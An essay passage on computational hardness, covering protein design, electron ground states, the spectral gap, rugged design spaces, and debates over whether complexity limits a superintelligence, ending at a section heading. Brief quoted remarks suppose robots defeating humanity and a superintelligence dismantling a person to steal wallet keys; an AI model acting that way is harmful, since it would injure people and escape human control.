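A protein is a chain of amino acids, each with one of 20 kinds of side chain. Together, the side chains determine the protein's shape and function. In a common form of protein design, the designer starts with a fixed backbone and looks for the side chains that make it most stable by giving the lowest total energy. Pierce and Winfree (2002) proved in *Protein Design is NP-hard* that this problem is NP-hard.

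Hallen and Donald (2018), in *Protein Design by Algorithm*, give the exact problem. A side chain tends to settle into one of a few shapes, called rotamers. At each position i, the designer picks a rotamer rᵢ, which fixes both the amino acid and its shape. The total energy is

E = Σᵢ Eᵢ(rᵢ) + Σⱼ<ᵢ Eᵢⱼ(rᵢ, rⱼ).

The first sum adds the energy of each side chain by itself, and the second adds an energy for every pair. A program can calculate these energies in advance, so the input is a table of them and the task is to find the combination of rotamers with the smallest E. A protein with 100 free positions has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences, which by Lloyd's estimate is more than a computer made of the whole universe could test one by one.

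### A logic puzzle turned into a protein

We can prove that this task is NP-hard by showing how to turn any logic puzzle of a certain kind into a table of energies, so that the best protein gives the answer to the puzzle. Suppose a host is deciding which of three guests, Ana, Ben and Cleo, to invite, and must follow four rules. The protein has one position for each rule, and the side chains available at that position stand for the ways to satisfy the rule.

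| Position | Rule | Available side chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one guest comes | Ana in, Ben in, Cleo in |
| 2 | Ana comes only if Ben does | Ana out, Ben in |
| 3 | Ben and Cleo do not both come | Ben out, Cleo out |
| 4 | Ben comes only if Ana does | Ben out, Ana in |

Every side chain has an energy of 0 by itself. A pair has an energy of 1 if its labels contradict each other, as with "Ana in" at position 1 and "Ana out" at position 2, and 0 otherwise. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible proteins. The choice "Ana in, Ana out, Ben out, Ben out" contains one contradiction, so its total energy is 1. The choice "Cleo in, Ana out, Ben out, Ben out" contains none, so its total energy is 0. Its labels give a correct answer to the puzzle, which is to invite only Cleo.

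A protein with zero energy always gives a correct guest list, because the host can follow all its labels without contradiction and each label satisfies the rule at its position. Conversely, a correct guest list satisfies each rule in at least one way, so choosing a matching side chain at every position gives a protein with zero energy. For example, inviting Ana and Ben but not Cleo gives the labels "Ana in, Ben in, Cleo out, Ana in".

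If the host adds two more rules, that Cleo cannot come and that Ana cannot come, the puzzle has no solution. Each rule adds a position to the protein with only one available side chain, and the protein's lowest possible energy rises to 1. Finding the lowest energy therefore also shows whether the puzzle has a solution.

The translation is fast because a puzzle with m rules, each with at most three ways to satisfy it, becomes a protein with m positions and at most 9m(m−1)/2 pair energies. Solving such puzzles for any number of guests is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-hard, so protein design is NP-hard too.

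Accepting an approximate answer does not help in the worst case. If each contradiction adds 1,000 units of energy instead of 1, a method that always comes within 999 units of the minimum still settles the puzzle. Hallen and Donald therefore describe the problem as NP-hard even to approximate.

### Why protein designers still succeed

The proof relies on choosing the energies freely. In a large puzzle, any rule may conflict with any other, so side chains at opposite ends of the protein may have to clash. In a real protein, physics sets the energies, and many pairs of side chains barely interact. Winfree, in *Erik's Molecular Computation*, notes that the hardness result treats the energy function as part of the problem's specification, and suggests that designers may do better by using the specific properties of real protein energies.

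Hallen and Donald explain that designers can ignore pairs with very small interaction energies, which leaves a sparse network of interactions. If removing a few positions at a time splits this network into separate pieces, an algorithm can optimise it piece by piece, storing only the best result for each combination of rotamers at the cut. When the number of positions in each cut stays below a fixed limit, the algorithm finds the exact optimum in polynomial time.

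Another exact method, dead-end elimination, compares two rotamers at the same position. It discards one if switching to the other would lower the energy whatever the designer chose elsewhere. Checking every combination of those choices would be as hard as the original problem, so the method finds the choice least favourable to the switch at each other position separately and adds up the results. This test is quick and never discards part of the best design, although it may keep some rotamers that it could safely discard. A second algorithm then searches the remaining rotamers. According to Hallen and Donald, computers can efficiently find a provably optimal answer in most biophysically relevant cases.

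The exact optimum is also less valuable than it seems, because the formula is only a model of a protein. Hallen and Donald note that real side chains and backbones move, and that allowing the side chains to move slightly often changes which sequence is best. Designers have nonetheless produced new enzymes and proteins with structures not found in nature.

Changing the formulation can also remove the hardness. *On the computational complexity of sequence design problems* compares two ways of defining an energy whose minimum should give a protein-like sequence. The canonical method is intractable, but an efficient algorithm solves the grand canonical method exactly. Protein design therefore meets the condition on size but usually fails the other three. A required function might still require a protein with unusually dense interactions, but the theorem does not show that any such function exists.

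### Calculating how electrons behave

Choosing a protein is hard because there are so many candidates. In chemistry and materials science, calculating the properties of even one candidate can also be hard. Many of these properties depend on the ground state, the arrangement of electrons with the lowest energy.

In *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, Schuch and Verstraete (2007) study the Hubbard model, a standard simplified model of a material. Electrons hop between neighbouring points on a square grid, and two electrons at the same point repel each other. The version in the proof adds a magnetic field that can differ from point to point. The problem is to calculate the ground-state energy to within 1 divided by some polynomial in the grid's size.

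Schuch and Verstraete prove that this Hubbard problem is complete for QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. A quantum computer can quickly check a yes-answer to a QMA problem if given a suitable quantum state as proof, but most specialists do not expect quantum computers to find the answers quickly. QMA contains NP, so a fast method for the Hubbard problem would also solve every problem in NP quickly.

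The proof starts from a grid of quantum spins, which behave like tiny magnets and are coupled to their neighbours in many different ways. Other researchers had already shown that finding the ground-state energy of this system is QMA-hard. Schuch and Verstraete replace each coupling with a chain of three spins and apply a strong magnetic field to the middle one. The field nearly freezes the middle spin, but the outer spins still influence each other through it. A few rounds of this make all the couplings the same, so only the local fields encode the original problem. A Hubbard model with one electron per point and strong repulsion behaves like this final grid.

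The result also limits density functional theory, the most widely used method for simulating electrons. This method calculates the ground-state energy as

E₀ = min over ρ of {V[ρ] + F[ρ]},

where ρ describes how the electrons are distributed and V[ρ] is their energy in the outside electric and magnetic fields. The term F[ρ], the universal functional, covers the electrons' motion and their repulsion from one another, and has the same form for every molecule and material. If chemists had a fast and sufficiently accurate way to calculate F, they could find the minimum efficiently and solve the Hubbard problem. Calculating F to this accuracy is therefore QMA-hard, and no single efficient formula is likely to work for all materials.

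Most engineers do not need such a formula. The proof depends on setting a separate magnetic field at every point, whereas a typical crystal repeats the same arrangement. The proof also requires stricter accuracy as the system grows, but Schuch and Verstraete acknowledge that much lower accuracy, such as a fixed error, is usually enough in practice. They also prove that an older method, Hartree–Fock, involves an NP-complete problem, yet chemists still use it widely.

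A large material with strongly interacting electrons and no regular pattern comes closer to meeting the conditions. Engineers could often choose another material whose properties are easier to calculate, or make a sample and measure it. If neither is possible, they cannot use a computer to confirm that a proposed blueprint works. This is a more serious problem than the clashing parts, because a design for those is easy to check.

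### A question no algorithm can settle

Some questions about materials are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that a basic question in the physics of materials is also undecidable.

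The spectral gap is the difference between a system's lowest energy and its next lowest. Cubitt and colleagues consider particles on a square grid that interact only with their nearest neighbours, in the same way everywhere, so three finite matrices describe the whole system. They ask whether the system is gapped or gapless as the grid grows without end. It is gapped if it has a single ground state and the gap stays above some fixed positive value for all sufficiently large grids. It is gapless if, in the limit, a continuous range of energies begins directly above the ground state. Some systems are neither, but telling gapped from gapless is undecidable even when the system is guaranteed to be one or the other.

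Cubitt and colleagues turn the halting problem into this question. They design the interactions so that the ground state records every step of a computation, an idea that goes back to the physicist Richard Feynman. One number in the interactions encodes the program's input. A second set of interactions acts like floor tiles whose edges must match, and forces the grid into a pattern of squares whose sizes are all the powers of four. Each square contains a copy of the computation, and larger squares give it more room and time.

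If the program halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds a little energy. The number of these squares grows with the area of the grid, so their total energy grows without limit. If the program never halts, no square adds this energy. A final set of interactions turns this difference into a gap of at least 1 if the program halts and no gap if it doesn't. An algorithm that could always recognise a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

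Some of these systems look gapless in small samples, but a gap suddenly appears once the grid reaches a certain size. No algorithm can calculate this size in general, so studying larger and larger samples is not a reliable way to predict what happens in the limit.

Neither astronomical time nor a proof that P equals NP would solve the general spectral gap problem, but engineers build objects of finite size. A computer could in principle calculate the gap of any particular finite grid to any chosen accuracy, although the calculation might be far too large to carry out. Engineers also don't need an algorithm that works on every possible material, because they can choose a material whose gap physicists have already established. Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial", since each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and they did not know whether small changes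 to the interactions would destroy the undecidability. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the result to chains of particles, and *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) examines the effect of small changes in such chains.

### Rugged design spaces

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model is a simple way to see how interactions between parts make the best design harder to find. A design has N parts, each in one of two states. Each part contributes a value that depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. The model assigns these values at random, and the value of the whole design is their average.

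If each part's contribution is independent of the other parts (K = 0), an engineer can improve one part at a time and always reach the best design. If it depends on all the other parts (K = N−1), changing any part gives every part a new random contribution, so similar designs have unrelated values. A design is a local peak if it is better than all N designs that differ from it in one part. Each of these N+1 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that a given design is a local peak is 1/(N+1). With 20 parts, there are about a million designs and, on average, about 50,000 local peaks. An engineer who only makes single-part improvements will get stuck at one of them.

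Finding the best design is already NP-hard when K is 2, provided that each part can depend on any two others. We can show this using a list of conditions that each involve two switches, such as "A is on or B is off". Finding a setting that satisfies as many conditions as possible is NP-hard, even though a computer can quickly tell whether some setting satisfies all of them, using the same forced choices that solved the two-part version of the machine problem. We can turn this into a design problem with one part for each switch and one for each condition. The part for a condition contributes 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and the parts for switches contribute nothing, so the best design satisfies as many conditions as possible.

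When K is 1, each connected group of parts contains at most one loop of dependencies, and a computer can find the best design in polynomial time. The problem can also be easy for larger K if the dependencies have a simple pattern. For example, if the parts form a row and each depends only on the K parts after it, a program can move along the row and store the best result for each combination of options for the most recent K parts. This takes roughly N × 2ᴷ⁺¹ steps, or about two billion for a million parts with K equal to 10.

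The NK theorem shows only that the search is hard for the worst possible tables of contributions, and an engineer's table may have patterns that make it easier. A local peak may also be good enough.

### How interdependence slows improvement

Interactions between parts may also explain why some technologies improve faster than others. Kauffman and several economists proposed a model of industrial production in which changing one component affects the costs of others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) simplified this model and derived a formula for how quickly costs fall.

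In this model, a technology has n components, and changing any one of them affects d components, including itself. An inventor picks a component at random and draws new random costs for all d components it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost of those d components falls. If the technology has one component and each new cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of improving on a current cost c is c, and a successful change halves the cost on average. The cost therefore falls by about c²/2 per attempt, so after t attempts it is roughly proportional to 1/t.

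When d components change together, all of their new costs must be low at the same time, which is much less likely. McNerney and colleagues find that, after many attempts, the total cost is proportional to

t^(−α), where α = 1/(γd*).

Here γ measures how difficult it is to improve a single component, and d* is the design complexity. If every component affects the same number of components, d* equals d. Otherwise, it depends on bottlenecks. A component can improve whenever an inventor changes any component that affects it, and its best chance comes from the change that involves the fewest components. The design complexity is the number of components in that smallest change, taken for the component where this number is largest. The total number of components does not affect α.

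According to this formula, halving the cost requires 2^(γd*) times as many attempts, which is eight times as many if γd* is 3 and about a million times as many if it is 20. A ten-million-fold increase in attempts would cut costs by a factor of about 215 in the first case and only 2.2 in the second. Accelerated research would therefore improve some technologies much more than others, even among those that inventors can keep improving indefinitely.

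McNerney and colleagues tested the formula in simulations, where it correctly predicted the average rate of improvement. In designs with a single bottleneck, costs stayed nearly level for long periods and then dropped sharply. They also plotted historical costs for coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors, and fitted a power law to each. A typical reported fall in cost for real technologies is 20% each time cumulative production doubles, which corresponds to a γd* of about 3. But McNerney and colleagues did not measure the design complexity of these four technologies, so the historical data show the shape of the curve but don't test the formula. When the paper appeared, co-author Jessika Trancik told MIT News that the team was still working on the empirical analysis.

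Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, carried out the first such test across many technologies. They studied 27 domains whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. To estimate how strongly the components in each domain interact, they counted six keywords in its patents, including "prevent", which often signals an unwanted side effect. Domains with fewer of these keywords tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the keyword count was 0.56 (p = 0.002). This result supports the predicted direction, but the keyword count accounts for only about 31% of the variation between domains and is a crude measure of interaction.

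The model's random inventor is also much less capable than a real engineer. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better by using scientific knowledge and learning from earlier designs. An engineer can also change the pattern of interactions, which the model holds fixed. A redesign that lowered γd* from 20 to 3 would help far more than making a thousand times as many attempts.

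Physics may limit how far engineers can separate the parts. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with high-power machines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can largely isolate the components. In a high-power machine, components must match one another to transfer energy efficiently, and they produce heat and other side effects that disturb nearby components. Limits on weight and size also force some components to do several jobs. For these machines, a design with fewer interactions may be heavier or less efficient.

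## Does computational hardness limit what a superintelligence can do?

People who expect computational hardness to limit AI may mean that AI will be weak, because most worthwhile problems are so hard that even a superintelligence would do only slightly better than people. Or they may mean that nobody, however intelligent, will ever find certain designs. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, an AI could outperform every human organisation at nearly everything and still never find a particular molecule. Most of the published debate concerns the first claim, but the prospects of a very long-lived civilisation depend more on the second.

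### Naam's argument from diminishing returns

The novelist Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that AI will not have a "hard takeoff", in which each AI quickly designs a better one until machines far surpass people within days or even minutes. His main reason is that important problems become much harder as they grow. Computing power per dollar has increased trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet chemists still cannot solve the exact equations for more than a few electrons. Even their fastest and least accurate approximations take time proportional to the square of the problem's size (N²).

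Naam considers what would happen if designing an intelligent machine were also an N² problem. Suppose a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can do twice as much design work as the team did, but on an N² problem this improves the result only by a factor of √2, so its successor is about 40% more intelligent than it is. That successor is only √2 times as intelligent as its designer, so the next gain is the square root of √2, or about 19%. Together, all the later gains multiply the first AI's intelligence by 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which never exceeds 2. Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, graphed other growth rates and found a takeoff only when difficulty grows linearly or almost linearly.

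This ceiling depends on giving every generation the same amount of time. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the first AI's is 2, an AI of intelligence I designs a successor of intelligence 2√I, and the sequence 2, 2.83, 3.36, ... approaches 4. If every generation works T times as long, the successor's intelligence is 2√(T·I) and the sequence approaches 4T. A million times as long per generation would therefore raise the ceiling to four million. Quadratic difficulty may rule out a sudden takeoff, but it would hardly limit a civilisation with astronomical time.

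Exponential difficulty would limit self-improvement. If each additional unit of intelligence doubles the work, the ceiling is again 4, and giving each generation a million times as long raises it only to about 27. Naam considers exponential difficulty quite possible, but nobody has measured how hard it is to design intelligence. Later mathematical work has not settled the outcome either. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes cases in which self-improvement explodes, only multiplies the speed of progress, or soon fizzles out.

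Naam's example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, some of which then help design the next ones. This feedback has never caused a takeoff, and each doubling has taken roughly the same time. Progress has not hit a ceiling either, partly because the industry kept adding researchers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the pace of chip improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They point out that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning computers from other work.

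Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, agrees with Naam that there will be no hard takeoff. If the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 possible improvements to test, each requiring 12 hours of training and testing, one round takes 1.4 years. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI will fit on one computer after 20 years, or run 10,000 times faster on the original machines. Society would then change enormously even if no AI ever became more intelligent than the first. So even if Naam's calculation is correct, it describes a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself much more than a limit on what AI can do.

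### Walsh and Yampolskiy on complexity

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would grow exponentially. One of his arguments is that exponential improvement cannot keep up with work that grows faster than exponentially. Suppose a computer doubles in speed every year and must find the best order for n steps by trying every order. There are n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 orders, so going from 20 steps to 21 multiplies the work by 21, and the computer needs 4.4 years of doubling before it can finish in the same time. Going from 1,000 steps to 1,001 takes ten years of doubling.

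The number of steps needed to solve a problem may depend more on the method than on the problem. Trying every round trip through n places takes a number of steps that grows like n!, but a 1962 method that stores the best route through each subset of places takes only about n²2ⁿ. Walsh acknowledges that many hardness results concern the worst case and that AI often solves such problems in practice with heuristics. But he adds that heuristics also have fundamental limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems well, "even approximately".

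In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence does not have to solve undecidable problems, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is a good answer to the claim that AI will be weak. His suggestion that new kinds of computer could avoid most complexity limits is much less convincing. Quantum search only doubles the number of yes-or-no choices a computer can handle, and nobody knows how to build a "hypercomputer" that computes what ordinary computers cannot.

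Yampolskiy was more pessimistic in earlier work. He wrote that if P and NP differ, some problems will remain only approximately solvable, and any better solutions will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. But intelligence produces better algorithms, which can help far more than hardware.

Walsh also argues that an AI could improve forever without getting far. For example, if each improvement is half as large as the last, its intelligence may never more than double. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. This is true, but the series grows very slowly. If each term were one year's improvement, the total after 13.8 billion years, the age of the universe, would be only about 24.

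### Gwern's reconstruction

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern accepts the logic of the argument that computational hardness would keep AI weak, but considers every premise about the tasks and their rewards questionable or false. According to this argument, most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult, and such tasks are solvable only at small sizes. The best agent could therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and would gain only slightly greater rewards, with small long-term consequences. If every AI had only small consequences, all AIs together would too.

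Most hardness proofs concern methods that give the exact answer in every case, which agents rarely need. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about n² steps on the worst lists of n items. Merge sort never takes more than about n log n, but programmers often prefer quicksort because it is usually faster. An agent can also use what it knows about a particular task. Any sorting method that only compares items needs about n log n steps, but if the items are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can count how often each number appears, which takes about n steps.

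Agents can also change the task. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at navigating, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. A self-driving car can use laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Engineers can likewise choose a material whose properties are easy to calculate.

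Two agents facing the same growth rate can also differ greatly in speed. Carefully written code and specialised chips can make a program run many times faster, and an intelligent agent can obtain more computers. Gwern objects that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation, even though people have already used their intelligence to take control of much of the Earth's energy. This reply is strong when the required computation grows polynomially but much weaker when it grows exponentially.

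*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, a blog essay, argues that computational hardness does limit AI, using everyday examples such as arranging meetings, seating wedding guests and packing a suitcase. It says that small improvements in an AI's answers to such problems can require exponentially more computation. A reader replied that the AI could give the packing problem to specialised software and accept a good answer, even if it isn't optimal. In the discussion, the author mostly agreed with Gwern and described complexity as a soft limit that applies in some circumstances.

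### Large returns from small advantages

Even if a superintelligence could solve only slightly larger problems than people, the rewards might still be substantial. Gwern gives the example of a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes. If its profit margin is only a few percent of revenue, the saving gives it a large advantage over its rivals.

Chess programs have become far stronger than the best human players despite diminishing returns to computing power. A chart on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that the best programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line over more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially. A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent scores about 64% on average. In 2016 the best program was rated about 3,358, while world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2,882. Gwern calculates that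 the program would win about 94% of games against Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches.

The human brain also shows that enormous consequences are possible despite diminishing returns. It has 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat's, and Gwern argues that each added neuron probably brought less benefit than the last. Yet people have changed the planet and travelled to the Moon. Gwern quotes Aaronson as saying that robots could defeat humanity without a fast method for NP problems, and that they would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people inherited from evolution.

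These examples are good evidence against the claim that AI will be weak, but not against the claim that some designs are impossible to find. A chess program only has to beat its opponent, and a shipping company only has to be cheaper than its rivals. But a search that requires 10¹⁵⁰ trials remains infeasible even for a system twice as fast as every other.

### Record round trips and giant logic puzzles

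Some computationally hard problems can be solved exactly even at large sizes, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of points. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* reports an exact solution for 85,900 points in a chip-design problem from Bell Laboratories. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. The table shows some of the largest problems for which researchers had found a provably shortest route, according to the University of Waterloo.

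| Year | Points in the round trip |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 120 |
| 1987 | 2,392 |
| 1994 | 7,397 |
| 1998 | 13,509 |
| 2004 | 24,978 |
| 2006 | 85,900 |

Faster computers explain very little of this growth. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it rose about 700,000-fold between 1977 and 2006. For a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, that increase would have added only 19 points.

Most of the improvement came from better ways to rule out routes. The program Concorde first solves an easier version of the problem, in which a route may use fractions of a connection. The answer cannot be longer than the shortest real route, so it gives a lower bound. Concorde then raises the bound by adding conditions that every real route satisfies. When this stops working, it splits the problem into cases. If the lower bound for a case exceeds the length of the best known route, Concorde discards every route in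 that case without examining each one.

As with the Swedish tour, heuristics often find the best answer well before anyone can prove it is the best. For a tour of 81,998 stops in South Korea, a heuristic program by Keld Helsgaun found routes of the same length in three independent runs. According to the University of Waterloo, it took another two months to prove that no shorter route exists. For a Japanese tour of 40,426 stops, the university reports that the proof took a further eight weeks.

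For the largest problems, researchers have only near-optimal routes. By June 2020, the University of Waterloo had recorded a route for the World TSP, which has 1,904,711 places, that was at most 0.047% longer than the shortest possible one. Work since September 2003 had shortened the best known route by only 0.02%. Returns had clearly diminished, but closing the remaining gap would hardly matter to a traveller.

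Logic puzzles from industry can be even larger. Software can plan a sequence of actions by translating the task into a SAT problem, the general form of 3-SAT, with a true-or-false variable for each fact at each moment. One variable might represent whether a certain satellite points at a certain star at step 7. Gwern cites work by Jussi Rintanen (2012), whose planner solved a satellite problem with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, not counting translation time. The planner never had to undo a guess, even though the number of possible settings has about six million digits.

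Modern SAT solvers guess a variable's value, much like the designer choosing between two possible parts for each slot, and work out everything that follows from it. When they reach a contradiction, they identify the guesses responsible and add a new condition that forbids that combination. This works well when a few variables determine many others. For instance, the direction a satellite faces at step 7 depends heavily on its direction at step 6.

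Theorem proving is also evidence against the claim that hard problems will keep AI weak. Searching for a proof of limited length is NP-complete, and Gwern lists theorem proving among the tasks that are said to limit AI. Yet Genewein and colleagues note that by 2026, AI had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time.

### Problems that resist heuristics

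Solvers do much worse on puzzles without useful regularities. In random 3-SAT, each condition involves three randomly chosen variables and forbids one of their eight possible combinations. With n variables and m conditions, the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ, which falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.2 conditions per variable. In experiments, though, puzzles go from almost always solvable to almost always unsolvable at about 4.27 conditions per variable, and the hardest puzzles lie near this threshold.

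Solvers that handle planning problems with millions of variables may fail to prove that a random puzzle near the threshold has no solution, even if the puzzle has only several hundred variables. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi gave a partial explanation in *Many Hard Examples for Resolution* (1988). They studied resolution, the kind of reasoning most industrial solvers use, and proved that for almost all random puzzles with a high enough fixed number of conditions per variable, any resolution proof of unsolvability has exponential length. The theorem does not assume that P and NP differ, but a solver that reasons in another way might avoid this limit.

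Finding a solution that exists can be much easier than proving that none does. In 2002 the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation, a heuristic that can solve random puzzles with a million variables and about 4.2 conditions per variable. The difference matters to engineers, who usually need to find a working design and seldom need to prove that there isn't one.

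Theorems about approximation also support Walsh's claim that heuristics have limits. Suppose the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible in a 3-SAT puzzle where every condition involves three different variables. Setting each variable by coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average, because each condition forbids one combination out of eight. In *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001), the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for puzzles in which all the conditions can be satisfied at once. Unless P equals NP, then, no fast method can do noticeably better than coin tossing on every such puzzle.

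Håstad's proof relies on the fact that, for any problem in NP, evidence for a yes-answer can be written so that a checker needs to read only three bits, chosen at random. The format specifies whether their sum should be odd or even, and the checker tests for that. Good evidence passes nearly all of these tests. If the true answer is no, nothing anyone writes can pass more than slightly over half of them.

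Håstad turns this into a puzzle by treating each bit of the evidence as a variable. Each test can be written as four conditions on three variables, and any bits that fail the test break exactly one of the four. If half the tests fail, one eighth of the conditions break and 7/8 hold. A method that reliably satisfied more than 7/8 of the conditions whenever nearly all of them could hold at once would therefore distinguish yes-answers from no-answers and solve every problem in NP. Håstad used a more complicated test for puzzles in which all the conditions can hold.

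Other hard problems are much easier or much harder to approximate. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell found polynomial-time methods for planning a round trip between points on a flat map that come within any chosen percentage of the shortest route. Håstad and later David Zuckerman showed that even an extremely rough approximation is hard for the problem in Aaronson's example, finding the largest clique in a network. Walsh is therefore right that some problems are hard to approximate as well as to solve exactly. But these theorems limit only what a method can guarantee for every input. Rintanen's planner, for example, satisfied all 70 million conditions of its satellite problem, not just 7/8 of them.

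### Powerful but not omnipotent

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and to take perhaps a tenth of the time. They still accept complexity limits, and call adding computing power "famously ineffective for NP-hard problems", which people often solve with good heuristics and approximations instead.

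They see no contradiction between these views. They think millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running many times faster than a person, would almost certainly amount to a superintelligence, even if none was individually more intelligent than a human. They count complexity theory among the limits on what a superintelligence could do, but not among the seven main obstacles to building one. Those obstacles include a shortage of training data, rising costs and the difficulty of evaluating superhuman work.

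This agrees closely with Gwern, who concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. Heuristics have succeeded on large problems, so this conclusion is a well-supported answer to the claim that AI will be weak. But it does not establish what a superintelligence would be unable to build.

### An illustration: a lock with a 500-bit key

Suppose a vault opens only when someone enters a particular string of 500 ones and zeros. Its maker chose the string by tossing a coin 500 times, set the lock and destroyed every other record of the key. A wrong key has no effect and gives no hint about the right one. The right key would fit into 63 bytes, about the length of a short sentence, and would open the vault in a second. Opening the vault is therefore physically possible, and the only obstacle is finding the key.

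There are 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰, possible keys. Even if each of the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimates for the universe tested one key, the chance of finding the right one would be about one in 3 × 10³⁰. A superintelligence could not improve these odds, because every untested key is equally likely to be right. This holds even if P equals NP, because the lock provides no information that an algorithm could use.

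Real cryptography usually gives an attacker more information. Suppose the maker publishes a formula that scrambles any key into a code, together with the code for the correct key. Anyone can then test keys on a computer and look for a regularity in the formula. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were fast enough in practice, the attacker could find a key that produces the code. A quantum computer could also search for one in about 2²⁵⁰, or 1.8 × 10⁷⁵, steps. That is far more than one star system could perform in a billion years, but less than Lloyd's total for the universe. Cryptographers believe that good scrambling formulas have no regularity that makes the search easy, but nobody has proved it.

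The lock also tests the first point in *10 quick takes about AGI*, by the blogger Max H. Max H argues that hardness theorems concern general methods for whole families of problems, so someone may still solve a particular case by using a regularity, a heuristic or a lucky guess, or may avoid the need to solve it. Max H concludes that results from complexity theory are mostly irrelevant to the practical limits of AI.

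Max H is right that the usual theorems about growth rates do not apply to a single case. For any single lock, a very short program exists that opens it immediately by printing the correct key, but nobody can write that program without already knowing the key. A single case can therefore still be out of reach in practice. This lock is so hard to open because there is no information about which keys are more promising.

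Avoiding a computationally hard problem is often better than solving it. Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets without a breakthrough in mathematics, by intercepting computers in the mail, planting weaknesses in software and stealing keys. A commenter on Max H's post argues that a superintelligence that could take apart a person and their computer would have no reason to crack the keys to their bitcoin wallet.

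A hard computation cannot always be avoided. Suppose the 500-bit key encrypts the only copy of an archive, the cipher has no useful weakness, and no trace of the key or the original text survives. A civilisation may then never read the archive, however long the civilisation lasts. This is a counterexample to the EA Forum wiki's version of the technological completion conjecture but not to Bostrom's, because reading one lost archive is not an important basic capability.

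### Does any important technology resemble the lock?

Small changes to the lock can make it easy to open. Suppose it displays how many of the 500 digits are correct. A thief can change one digit at a time, keep each change that raises the number, and open the vault after about 500 tries. Or suppose the digits are split into 25 groups of 20, and each group has a light that comes on when all its digits are correct. The thief can solve each group separately, which takes at most 25 × 2²⁰, or about 26 million, tries in total.

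With five groups of 100 digits, the search takes at most about 6 × 10³⁰ tries. At one try per step, the cluster assumed for today's largest computers would need about two centuries. With two groups of 250 digits, even the computer around a star would fail. The total number of digits is the same in every case, so the difficulty depends on how many of them must be right together before the lock gives any sign of progress.

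The fraction of keys that work matters too. If one key in 10¹⁸ opened the lock, random guessing would take about 10¹⁸ tries on average, whether the keys had 100 digits or 500. A technology resembles the original lock only if working designs are extremely rare, failed designs give no clue about how to improve them, and no other kind of machine can provide the same capability.

Familiar technologies do not meet these conditions. An inefficient engine still turns, and a badly shaped wing still produces some lift, so engineers can measure whether a change helps. Much of engineering also consists of dividing a machine into parts, such as a pump or a circuit, that engineers can test before they build the rest, which is like having a light for each group of digits. Cryptographers, by contrast, must work hard to remove every such clue, and attackers have broken many ciphers because the designers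 left one in.

A closer match would be a machine that does nothing until many new parts work together, none of which can be tested outside it. Even then, engineers might learn from simulations or simpler machines. No theorem or experiment discussed here identifies an important technology for which all these options fail, or rules out that one exists.

A comment below Max H's post treats the computer processor as weak evidence that important technologies avoid computational hardness. Someone who didn't know modern processors existed might well guess that designing one would take an impossible amount of trial and error. But the example is biased, because we can only look at designs that somebody managed to find, such as processors, engines and aircraft.

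## Does nature find solutions that deliberate search cannot?

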